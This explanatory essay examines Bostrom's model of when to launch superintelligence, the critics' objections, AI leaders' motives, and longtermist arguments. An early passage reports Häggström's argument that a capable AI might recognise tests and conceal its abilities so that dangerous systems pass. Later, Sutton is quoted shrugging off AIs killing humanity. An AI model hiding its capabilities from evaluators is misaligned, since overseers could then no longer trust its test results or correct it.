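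The effect of testing on launch time and risk depends on the scenario. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after AGI and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer no longer holds back systems that keep passing the tests. Both are improvements by the model's measure, which includes lives saved by launching sooner.

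All this assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail its tests. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that this might be wrong, because a system clever enough to recognise a test may conceal what it can do. Its good results would then be little evidence that it is safe. In the worst case, the most capable and dangerous systems would pass most often, and a developer who followed Bostrom's policy would launch them early.

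### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, how to treat digital minds and what other civilisations might want. He considers them relevant but harder to handle. Counting possible future people could also change the advice, since he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely.

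In the models, early death is the worst possible outcome. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few powerful people might make superintelligence obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This could be worse than death, and a longer life would only make it worse. Anyone who gives it a substantial probability should lower their estimate of the average value of life after the launch. That estimate could fall below zero, in which case no amount of life extension would justify the risk.

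The paper also doesn't recommend any policy. Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might lose patience before a pause would be most useful. If it exempted military projects, it might push the work towards them. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making a sudden restart more dangerous than steady progress would have been. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its technical lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses in his tables.

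### Whether people want only more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the LessWrong thread that ordinary people care about many things the calculation ignores. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. This objection is compatible with the person-affecting view. If people are harmed when their hopes don't come true, then human extinction harms a living person who wants humanity to continue, in addition to cutting that person's life short.

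Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. In the paper he does consider love for family members, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since old people who care about their grandchildren would accept a delay while young people who care about their grandparents would want to hurry. He left people's wish that the world not end for a future analysis of existential risk. He thought AI might help people who want to understand the world by explaining it better. He added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He saw it as one of several moral theories that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament", and thought it worth finding out what the view implies.

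Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this gave the view far too much respect. He compared caring only about existing people to not wanting to die and being indifferent to killing others in the process. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The comparison is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to every living person and not just to oneself. His point about earlier generations is stronger. Every generation faces death, so if each one may bet the species on escaping it, one of those bets will eventually fail.

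Bostrom replied that real governments already act more as if they served their existing citizens than all possible future people. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the comfort of the present population, and they leave large debts behind. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from caring nothing about extinction. Both are right about governments, but only Habryka's point is relevant to the model, which gives future people no weight at all.

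Another commenter tested how much that zero matters. Using the model with safety progress but no discounting, the commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of the life expectancy they could get from the best selfish launch date, in order to protect future generations. When launching today is 20% risky and safety improves by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves them with 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. The remaining risk of extinction falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's corresponding table moved back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. (While rebuilding the model the commenter also found a misprint. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, where the table has 14.3.)

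This is a rough test, as the commenter admitted, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice instead of deriving it from a moral theory. The 10% is also a tenth of a hypothetical lifespan, and the loss falls on people who die during the delay. At the model's death rate, about a quarter of those now alive would die in 11 years. But the exercise shows that the case for an early launch is fragile. Near the best selfish date, moving the launch by a few years has little effect on average life expectancy but a large effect on the risk of extinction, so even a modest concern for posterity can change the recommendation.

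### What the 97% figure means

Under the stated assumptions, 97% is only the level of risk up to which launching raises average life expectancy. Readers have often taken it as the level of danger Bostrom finds acceptable, which he told a critic on LessWrong would be highly misleading. He built the later models because the first one leaves so much out.

The critic had started from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability that everyone dies also represent the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer it to the first, because it leaves some people alive.

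Bostrom replied that a programme of killing may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that equal chances can produce very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians. The critic pointed out that the difficulty remains with lower numbers. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, launching at a 32% risk is still optimal in the second model. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is serious, but it relies on a moral rule that none of his models contain. If such rules count, they might also forbid a company to expose the whole world to a 20% risk of death.

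An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One commenter wondered what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received the new medicine. Average remaining life, now 40 years, would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity received it, the average would rise to 176 years and the limit to 77%, even though nine in ten people would take that risk and gain nothing.

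The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years has also drawn criticism, since a million or a billion would have been no more arbitrary. Bostrom admitted that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, but answered that in the later models, even with a billion years, waiting would still be better than launching immediately in some cases that aren't extreme. The formulas support this. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, endless life would raise the level of risk at which to launch only from 15.1% to 15.6%.

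### Who has agreed to the operation

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but an AI launch could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Häggström calls the paper's failure to discuss consent shockingly elitist, and he doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. Suppose people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He suspects that most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, it would be paternalistic to launch on their behalf because a model shows that they would benefit.

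In his 2025 paper, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous system asks almost none of the eight billion people who might die. The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, is a precedent. The physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead without completely ruling it out.

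The taxi example leaves out most of what makes AI attractive, because five minutes is a trivial benefit compared with a cure for ageing. Häggström concedes that AI could do vastly more good than the jump, and he does not insist on zero risk. He borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", meaning the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new system, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Bostrom considers only a single launch, so his analysis does not account for this accumulation of risk.

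Häggström recognises that medical consent cannot simply be extended to the whole planet. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and past technological progress would have been impossible. But without a universal veto, some people must bear a risk they have rejected. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum. No existing institution could hold such a vote, but he cites polls suggesting that many people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence.

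Bostrom has in effect answered part of this charge. When Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help whoever has to choose. He sees who ought to decide about AI as a separate question, and thinks the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion, where he states without any "if" that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper that way.

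Delay also raises a problem of consent, since people who die while others wait for a safer launch may never have agreed to wait. A vote could settle that dispute legitimately, but only living people could take part, and a sufficiently old or ill electorate might vote to launch.

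## How far ahead technology leaders look

An old or ill chief executive might choose an early launch for the same reason that an old or ill electorate might vote for one, but without needing a vote. Some critics of the AI industry suspect that its leaders are hurrying because they want to see the results, and perhaps benefit from new medicine, before they die. This suspicion combines calculations about age and risk with a guess about the leaders' motives.

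### When age makes a difference

Under the rule for launching now or never, if success would add 20 years of life, someone with 40 years left gains from a launch as long as the risk is below 33%. The limit rises to 50% for someone with 20 years left and to 67% for someone with 10, who has little to lose and could triple their remaining life.

If success brings 1,400 years instead of an extra 20, all three limits exceed 97%. The gain is then so large that young and old people almost agree, but they disagree again when they can wait for a safer launch. The last column of the table uses Bostrom's timing model, assuming 1,400 years after a success and safety research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

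| Years left | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Highest acceptable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Best wait if a launch today is 50% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 67% | 99.3% | 4 months |

A selfish person with ten years left should therefore want to launch about nine years earlier than a selfish person with forty. But few of the best-known AI leaders are old enough to have only ten years left. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was born in 1983 and can probably expect about 40 more years, the same as the average person in Bostrom's model. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, is 55 and may have about 30. If successful AI added 20 years to each man's life, the highest risk of death that Musk could selfishly accept would be 40%, not far above Amodei's 33%.

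Wealth should make technology leaders more patient. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more reason to want an early launch than people who are satisfied and secure. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average. A healthy billionaire has an unusually good life to lose, so on these grounds alone the heads of AI companies should be less eager than most people to gamble on an early launch.

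Other rewards could outweigh that. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions "glory, profit, influence" as reasons some people might have for speeding up AI. Under the same rule, if success added 20 years and also made life twice as good for the person who achieved it, the limit for someone with 40 years left would rise from 33% to 67%. Having 30 fewer years to live would raise it by the same amount, so an ambitious 40-year-old may be as willing to gamble as a 75-year-old without such motives.

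### What leaders have said about death

A remark by Elon Musk best fits the suspicion that technology leaders judge existential risk by their own lifetimes. While presenting xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and answered that it would most likely be good. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the other possibility because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. Five months earlier, Musk had put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, according to Pillay (2025) in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*.

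Even so, his wish to witness superintelligence gave him little reason to hurry. In February 2025 he expected AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030, when he would be in his late fifties. A five-year delay would make him miss it only if he died during the delay, and the chance of that for a man his age is well under one in ten. The remark sounds more like resignation to something he thought was coming anyway.

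His comments on ageing don't suggest that he is desperate to escape it either. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that people are "pre-programmed to die" and would live longer if somebody changed the program, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. At Davos that month he called life extension, and maybe even the reversal of ageing, "highly likely", but he also worried that very long lives could bring an "ossification of society", according to TechSpot. He admitted that he had not spent much time on longevity research, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Living Forever Is 'Highly Likely'* notes. In 2022 he had opposed life extension because he thought most people never change their minds and society would be stuck with old ideas if they didn't die. IBTimes UK's *Musk Declares Human Death Could Be Beaten With 'Extremely Solvable' Longevity Breakthrough* describes the recent comments as a dramatic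 reversal, but the change is only partial, since he still worried at Davos that society would stop changing.

Amodei has a more personal reason to care about speed. His father died in 2006 after a long fight with a rare illness. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei, who was studying theoretical physics at Princeton, switched to biology. He later worked on proteins in and around tumours, concluded that the complexity of biology was "beyond human scale", and came to see AI as the only technology that might cope with it. He told this story to explain why he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, saying that his father died for lack of cures that could have come a few years earlier.

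This is the lifetime standard applied to other people. Amodei described the loss that Bostrom's models count, the deaths that occur while a cure is on its way, and did not say that he wants AI to save his own life. The story shows how much a particular family can lose because of a short delay. It is a weaker argument for risking everyone's life, because ordinary medical research produced that cure, and producing it sooner would not have endangered anybody outside a clinical trial.

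Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also thinks about delay in terms of the people who miss out. Asked about superintelligence in 2023, he said he was "haunted" by how late the industrial revolution reached the places where he grew up. He said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving fast, because it would mean abundance for eight billion people. The newsletter Obsolete includes his answer in a collection of executives' statements on existential risk.

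Technology leaders' investments are better evidence of what they want than a remark at a product launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. Google, then led by its co-founder Larry Page, set up Calico in 2013 to study ageing. Press reports have named Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as an investor in Altos Labs, which tries to rejuvenate cells.

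These investments show that several powerful people want to live longer, or to profit from others who do, but not that they are rushing towards superintelligence for that reason. A treatment for ageing that worked without superintelligence would weaken the case for rushing. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. An investor who fears both death and AI should fund longevity research and ask the AI companies to slow down.

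Some statements by technology leaders cover a period much shorter than a lifetime. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, dismissed existential risk by saying that nothing his company or others were working on "in the next year" came close to posing it. He may well have been right about that year, but a company that looks only one year ahead gets at most one year's warning.

Public statements also change with the speaker's circumstances. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Later that year, after OpenAI had become one of the most prominent companies in the world, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct and that we were heading towards "the best world ever". Obsolete attributes the shift to OpenAI's growing profitability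 and power, though Altman could also have changed his mind. Either way, one sentence from an interview is poor evidence of how far ahead someone plans.

### Leaders who look thousands of years ahead

Several of the same people look unusually far ahead. In 2022, Musk recommended MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* as "a close match for my philosophy". When SpaceX offered its shares to the public in 2026, it argued in its prospectus that life on a single planet carries "existential risk with a probability of one" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents*, 2026). The company added that it does not want humans to have the same fate as the dinosaurs.

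An extinction probability of one makes sense only over a very long period. The fossil record suggests that the risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year, or less than 0.2% over the 25 years before Musk turns 80. Human-made dangers may be far larger, but the risk from asteroids within the lifetimes of people now alive is too small to justify building a city on Mars.

Musk's pay for building it, however, depends on his staying at SpaceX. The board will give him a billion shares, worth $165 billion at the June price, if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. He must still be working for the company when the board certifies these achievements (Gioino, 2026, *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*). The prospectus gives no date for the colony, and Gioino suspects that the board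 designed the award partly to excite investors. If Musk takes the conditions seriously, he has a strong financial reason to want the colony finished within two or three decades, even though it is meant to protect humanity for millennia.

The Mars plan also gives him a reason to build capable AI soon. Gioino explains that the colony would need AI that can act by itself, since signals from Earth can take 20 minutes to arrive, and robots to build its habitats. A colony might protect humanity against an asteroid, but it would help less against a hostile superintelligence that could also travel to Mars.

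Bezos has paid for a more literal symbol of long-term thinking, a mechanical clock designed to keep time for 10,000 years. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in centuries and millennia, is building it inside a mountain on his land in Texas. Yet Bezos has shown little concern about AI. In 2018 he called the idea of an AI overlord that subjugates or kills everyone "overhyped", and in 2023 he said that AI was much more likely to save us than to destroy us, according to Obsolete. Someone who cares about the distant future but thinks the risk from AI is near zero has no reason to slow its development.

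Human extinction can even seem acceptable to people who take a long view and think the deep future could go well without us. According to second-hand accounts, Page regards superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution" and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding successful actions), has been more open. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him imagining AIs taking over and killing us all, then asking, "I mean, is it so bad?" He pointed out that humans had succeeded many earlier forms of life, and he found it arrogant to think that ours should last forever.

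This is why Bucar, a scholar of religion, pays attention to what leaders believe and not just to how far ahead they look. An eschatology, in her sense, is a picture of the future that also tells people what they ought to do now, and nobody needs to be religious to have one. Her examples include the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, who thinks people can build a better future through free childcare and buses, and the White House adviser Stephen Miller, who thinks the country can return to a better past through border controls and deportations.

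In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes a belief that superintelligence will solve all of humanity's problems, so developing it as fast as possible, with whatever resources it takes, is a moral duty. She considers this belief cult-like and treats SpaceX's version of it as speculative hype. Even if AI will be as powerful as its builders expect, the duty to hurry follows only if haste doesn't much reduce the chance of success.

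Bucar's account fits several of these people better than the claim that they cannot see past their own deaths. But it is difficult to test, because a prospectus would read the same whether a grand vision drove a person's choices or the person adopted it afterwards to justify choices made for money or status.

### Other reasons for haste

Yudkowsky and Soares know many of the founders of the leading AI companies and are among their harshest critics, but they don't think a wish to see superintelligence before death is the biggest factor at most of those companies. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* they quote Musk's remark from the Grok launch and accept that this wish is "clearly part of the story", but they don't think it is the only factor for him. A month before the launch, Musk had said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I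 do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

People may also join the industry because they think their own work barely changes the risk, which is a different reason from expecting a short life. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk of extinction is 20% if she stays out of the industry and 20.01% if she joins. Even if she cares a great deal about her own survival, the extra 1 in 10,000 may seem small next to a large salary and interesting work. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this explanation but think it portrays people as too calculating.

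Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to ordinary misjudgement. AI researchers have become used to exchanging double-digit estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, and stressed the 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Founders also tend to be optimists, because people who expect to fail seldom start companies. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the people who were most worried in 2015 were not the ones who founded OpenAI.

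Their historical examples are scientists who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who helped put lead into petrol, poisoned himself with lead while insisting that leaded petrol was safe. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during his alchemical research. All of them had selfish reasons to be careful. But people's concern for their own lives protects others only if they recognise the danger, and these men either didn't recognise it or didn't take it seriously enough.

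Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives understand the argument for extinction without feeling that it is true. They cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". They argue that somebody who pictured friends and children dying would not talk like that, though they admit that this is a guess about other people's minds. If it is right, asking these leaders to think further ahead would achieve little, because even a danger they place within their own lifetimes does not yet feel real to them.

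Competition is the explanation people inside the industry give most readily. Pillay reported that in April 2025 Amodei said building too fast risked losing control of AI, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that AI teams had repeatedly cut corners to launch before a competitor. Samuel Marks, who works on ways to supervise advanced AI at Anthropic, said after his former colleague Coxon resigned in September 2026 that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed and kept building because of competitive pressure (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

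Explaining the pace by competition is convenient for the people who do it, since it puts the responsibility on their rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI's founders did not talk about China when they began, and that people who feared both outcomes would at least have raised the possibility of a treaty. Still, competition, unlike age, explains why companies whose leaders differ in age and in their views of the far future all move at roughly the same speed.

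### What studies of age and short horizons found

There are too few AI companies to compare the decisions of older and younger leaders statistically. Economists and political scientists have made such comparisons in business and war, where there are many more cases.

Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, studied companies that regularly spent heavily on research and found that their chief executives spent less on it in their final years in office. A company normally has to subtract research spending from its profits at once, although the benefits may not arrive until a successor is in charge. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit can therefore gain by cutting research before leaving. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's shares, and the companies' performance did not seem to explain them.

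Later work made the result less certain. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, examined research, advertising and other spending around a change of chief executive and attributed most of the changes to poor performance. A struggling company is more likely both to cut its research budget and to lose its chief executive, so the cut can look like short-sightedness on the executive's part. They found signs of executives manipulating spending mainly in companies that were already doing badly.

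Studies of executives' age have mostly found that older executives take fewer risks. Matthew Serfling (2014), in *CEO Age and the Riskiness of Corporate Policies*, found that they invest less in research, run more diversified businesses and keep operating leverage lower, meaning that their companies have lower fixed costs relative to variable costs. Soojin Yim (2013), in *The Acquisitiveness of Youth*, found that a company whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition. Yim's explanation was that an acquisition usually brings the chief executive a large, permanent pay rise, which older executives have fewer years to enjoy, so their shorter horizon makes them more cautious.

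In international politics, age seems to have the opposite effect. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam, 2005) compared the ages of national leaders with records of military disputes between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, except in personalist regimes, where one ruler dominates the state. A leader with little time left may worry less about the long-run consequences of a war or feel more pressure to secure a place in history, but the association doesn't prove either explanation. Countries that expect trouble may also prefer older, more experienced leaders.

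Age may partly stand in for what a leader has lived through. Horowitz and Stam found in 2014 that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. So two leaders of the same age can view the same danger quite differently.

None of this research measures the motive in Bostrom's calculation, because presidents who start wars and executives who cut research budgets do not expect to live another thousand years as a result. The business studies are about time left in a job, which may be very different from time left to live, and many founders of technology companies have no plans to retire. If the pattern that Dechow and Sloan found also held at AI companies, a departing head might spend less on building more powerful systems, which would slow the race, but might also cut safety research whose benefits would come later.

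Their finding about share ownership may be more relevant, because founders often own a large part of their companies. Musk, for example, holds about five billion SpaceX shares. A share's price depends partly on profits expected many years from now, so large owners have a reason to care about what happens to the company after they leave. This incentive works well for ordinary investments, but buyers pay for profits and will hardly pay more for a share if humanity becomes slightly more likely to exist in a thousand years.

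## The case for counting the deep future

Share buyers have little reason to care about people who will live a thousand years from now. Some philosophers think that the rest of us have a very strong one. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- Future people matter morally, and they matter no less because they will live later.
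- There could be an enormous number of them.
- Some things that people do now change whether future people will exist, or how well they will live.
- The far-future effects of those actions can therefore outweigh the effects on everyone now alive.

### Two nuclear wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. Parfit guessed that most people would pick the difference between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as Jim Holt recounts in a 2021 essay for The New York Review of Books.

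In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills about 7.9 billion, and the second kills the remaining 80 million as well. If only present lives count, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to extinction. Parfit's answer depends on what the 80 million survivors could do next. If they rebuilt, and humanity then lasted as long as a typical mammal species, roughly 100 trillion people might still be born, over 10,000 times as many as the first war killed.

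Parfit's guess about other people was roughly right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. In another study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, about 69% of American and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad.

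### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros) and that ten billion people could live around each, or 10^23 people at a time. Assuming a life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds, each second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

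Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to advance technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might move the date of settlement by years or decades. Suppose the region stays usable for a billion years. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that time. Lowering the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point loses the same amount on average. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a ten-million-year delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

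Bostrom addressed this advice to utilitarians who count all possible lives. He noted that people who count only those already alive would have to balance speed against safety, the problem he took up in his 2026 paper.

### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the comparison with ordinary charity explicit. They argue that in the most important decisions people face, the best options are the ones best for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. These are mainly decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

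Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^24. For sceptics, they also use 10^18 and 10^14, the latter assuming that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years. Their benchmark is mosquito nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. The table compares the average number of lives that $100 would save.

| Spending | If 10^24 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
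|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, so $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. With 10^14 future people, $100 therefore saves an expected 100 lives.

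If the future is small, AI safety is the only remaining option in the table that beats the nets, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on what the money would achieve. The assumed 0.1% risk looks low beside the warnings of autumn 2026. At that risk, counting only the eight billion people now alive, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, a third of what the nets save. If the risk is 10% and the money is equally effective, $100 saves 0.8 lives, which is enough to justify the spending without counting the deep future.

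The calculation also assumes that the effects last. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade, so they look for choices between conditions that would each persist. The clearest example is the choice between human survival and extinction. The number of other such choices is disputed.

### People who may never exist

The person-affecting view denies that extinction wrongs the unborn. Parfit (2017) described a principle on which an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, so we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children. He thought this was deeply mistaken, but not obviously mistaken, because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

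The principle runs into the *non-identity problem*. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, so conceiving even slightly later normally produces a different child. In *The Weight of Forever*, Peter Wolfendale describes an example from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements first and have one who won't. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the child with migraines is no worse off, because a different child would have been born if she had waited. Her choice is worse for no one, so the principle gives no grounds for calling it wrong.

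Public policy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A serious climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so, after a few generations, who exists. Most people born into a hotter world in 2200 would not have been born in the cooler one. On a strict person-affecting view, we would therefore have no reason to prevent the warming for their sake, a conclusion that few people who hold the view about extinction want to accept.

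On a less strict version of this view, it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not whether any exist. This leads to the usual answers about migraines and climate change. Someone who holds this version can still accept much of strong longtermism because, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship might leave a huge population living badly.

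MacAskill objects that this position is inconsistent. If having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines or having the healthy child, then the two children must be equally good outcomes, and there is no reason to wait. The objection fails if having no child is neither better nor worse than having one, but not exactly as good either. Similarly, a career in law may be neither better nor worse than a career in music, and a small pay rise for lawyers would clearly make law a better career than it was without making it better than music.

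The impersonal view, which counts every good life as a gain, has its own unwelcome consequence. Imagine a billion people whose lives are each worth 100 on some scale. Now add another billion, far away, with lives worth 50, who affect nobody else. Their existence doesn't seem to make the world worse. Next, suppose everyone moves to 80. The worse-off gain 30 each and the better-off lose 20, so the world is happier in total and more equal. Two billion people at 80 therefore seem no worse than one billion at 100. Anyone who thinks adding good lives improves the world must call the larger population better. If we repeat these steps often enough, the best outcome is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and looked for a way to avoid it, but according to Wolfendale, MacAskill accepts it.

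Holt prefers a reason for caring about survival that needs neither view. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would feel if we knew that a supernova would destroy the world in a hundred years, after we had died naturally. He thought we would find it profoundly depressing. Cancer research, scholarship and the building of fair institutions would lose much of their point if nobody would inherit the results. This explains why living people have a stake in humanity's future, which Kulveit insisted they do in his objection to Bostrom. But it justifies concern for the coming centuries much better than concern for the next million years, a limit Holt is content to accept.

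### Discounting future benefits

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. The standard rule is the Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*ρ* = *δ* + *η* · *g*

Here *ρ* is the yearly discount rate on consumption, *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *δ* is 1%, *η* is 1 and *g* is 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

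The growth term, *η* · *g*, discounts future consumption because economists expect our descendants to be richer, and an extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If they turn out poorer, *g* is negative and the term makes a payment to them more valuable. It concerns the value of additional consumption, so it doesn't imply that later people matter less, and it gives no reason to care less about whether someone lives or dies.

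Pure time preference implies that later people matter less. At 1% a year, we would divide a benefit 1,000 years away by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so one death today would count as much as 21,000 deaths in 3026. Someone who used the same rate in 1026 would have valued one contemporary as much as 21,000 of us. Even if humanity kept its present size forever, its whole future would count for about 100 years of present welfare.

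Greaves and MacAskill concede that a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, and that in a survey, 38% of economists with expertise on the subject favoured a rate of zero. MacAskill gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass on a mountain path. If the glass cuts a child, that person is to blame, whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years.

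One defence of discounting is that people may care more about their contemporaries, as they do about their families. That could justify giving extra weight to everyone now alive. It is harder to see why a person born in 3126 should matter just over a third as much as one born in 3026, when both are strangers to us.

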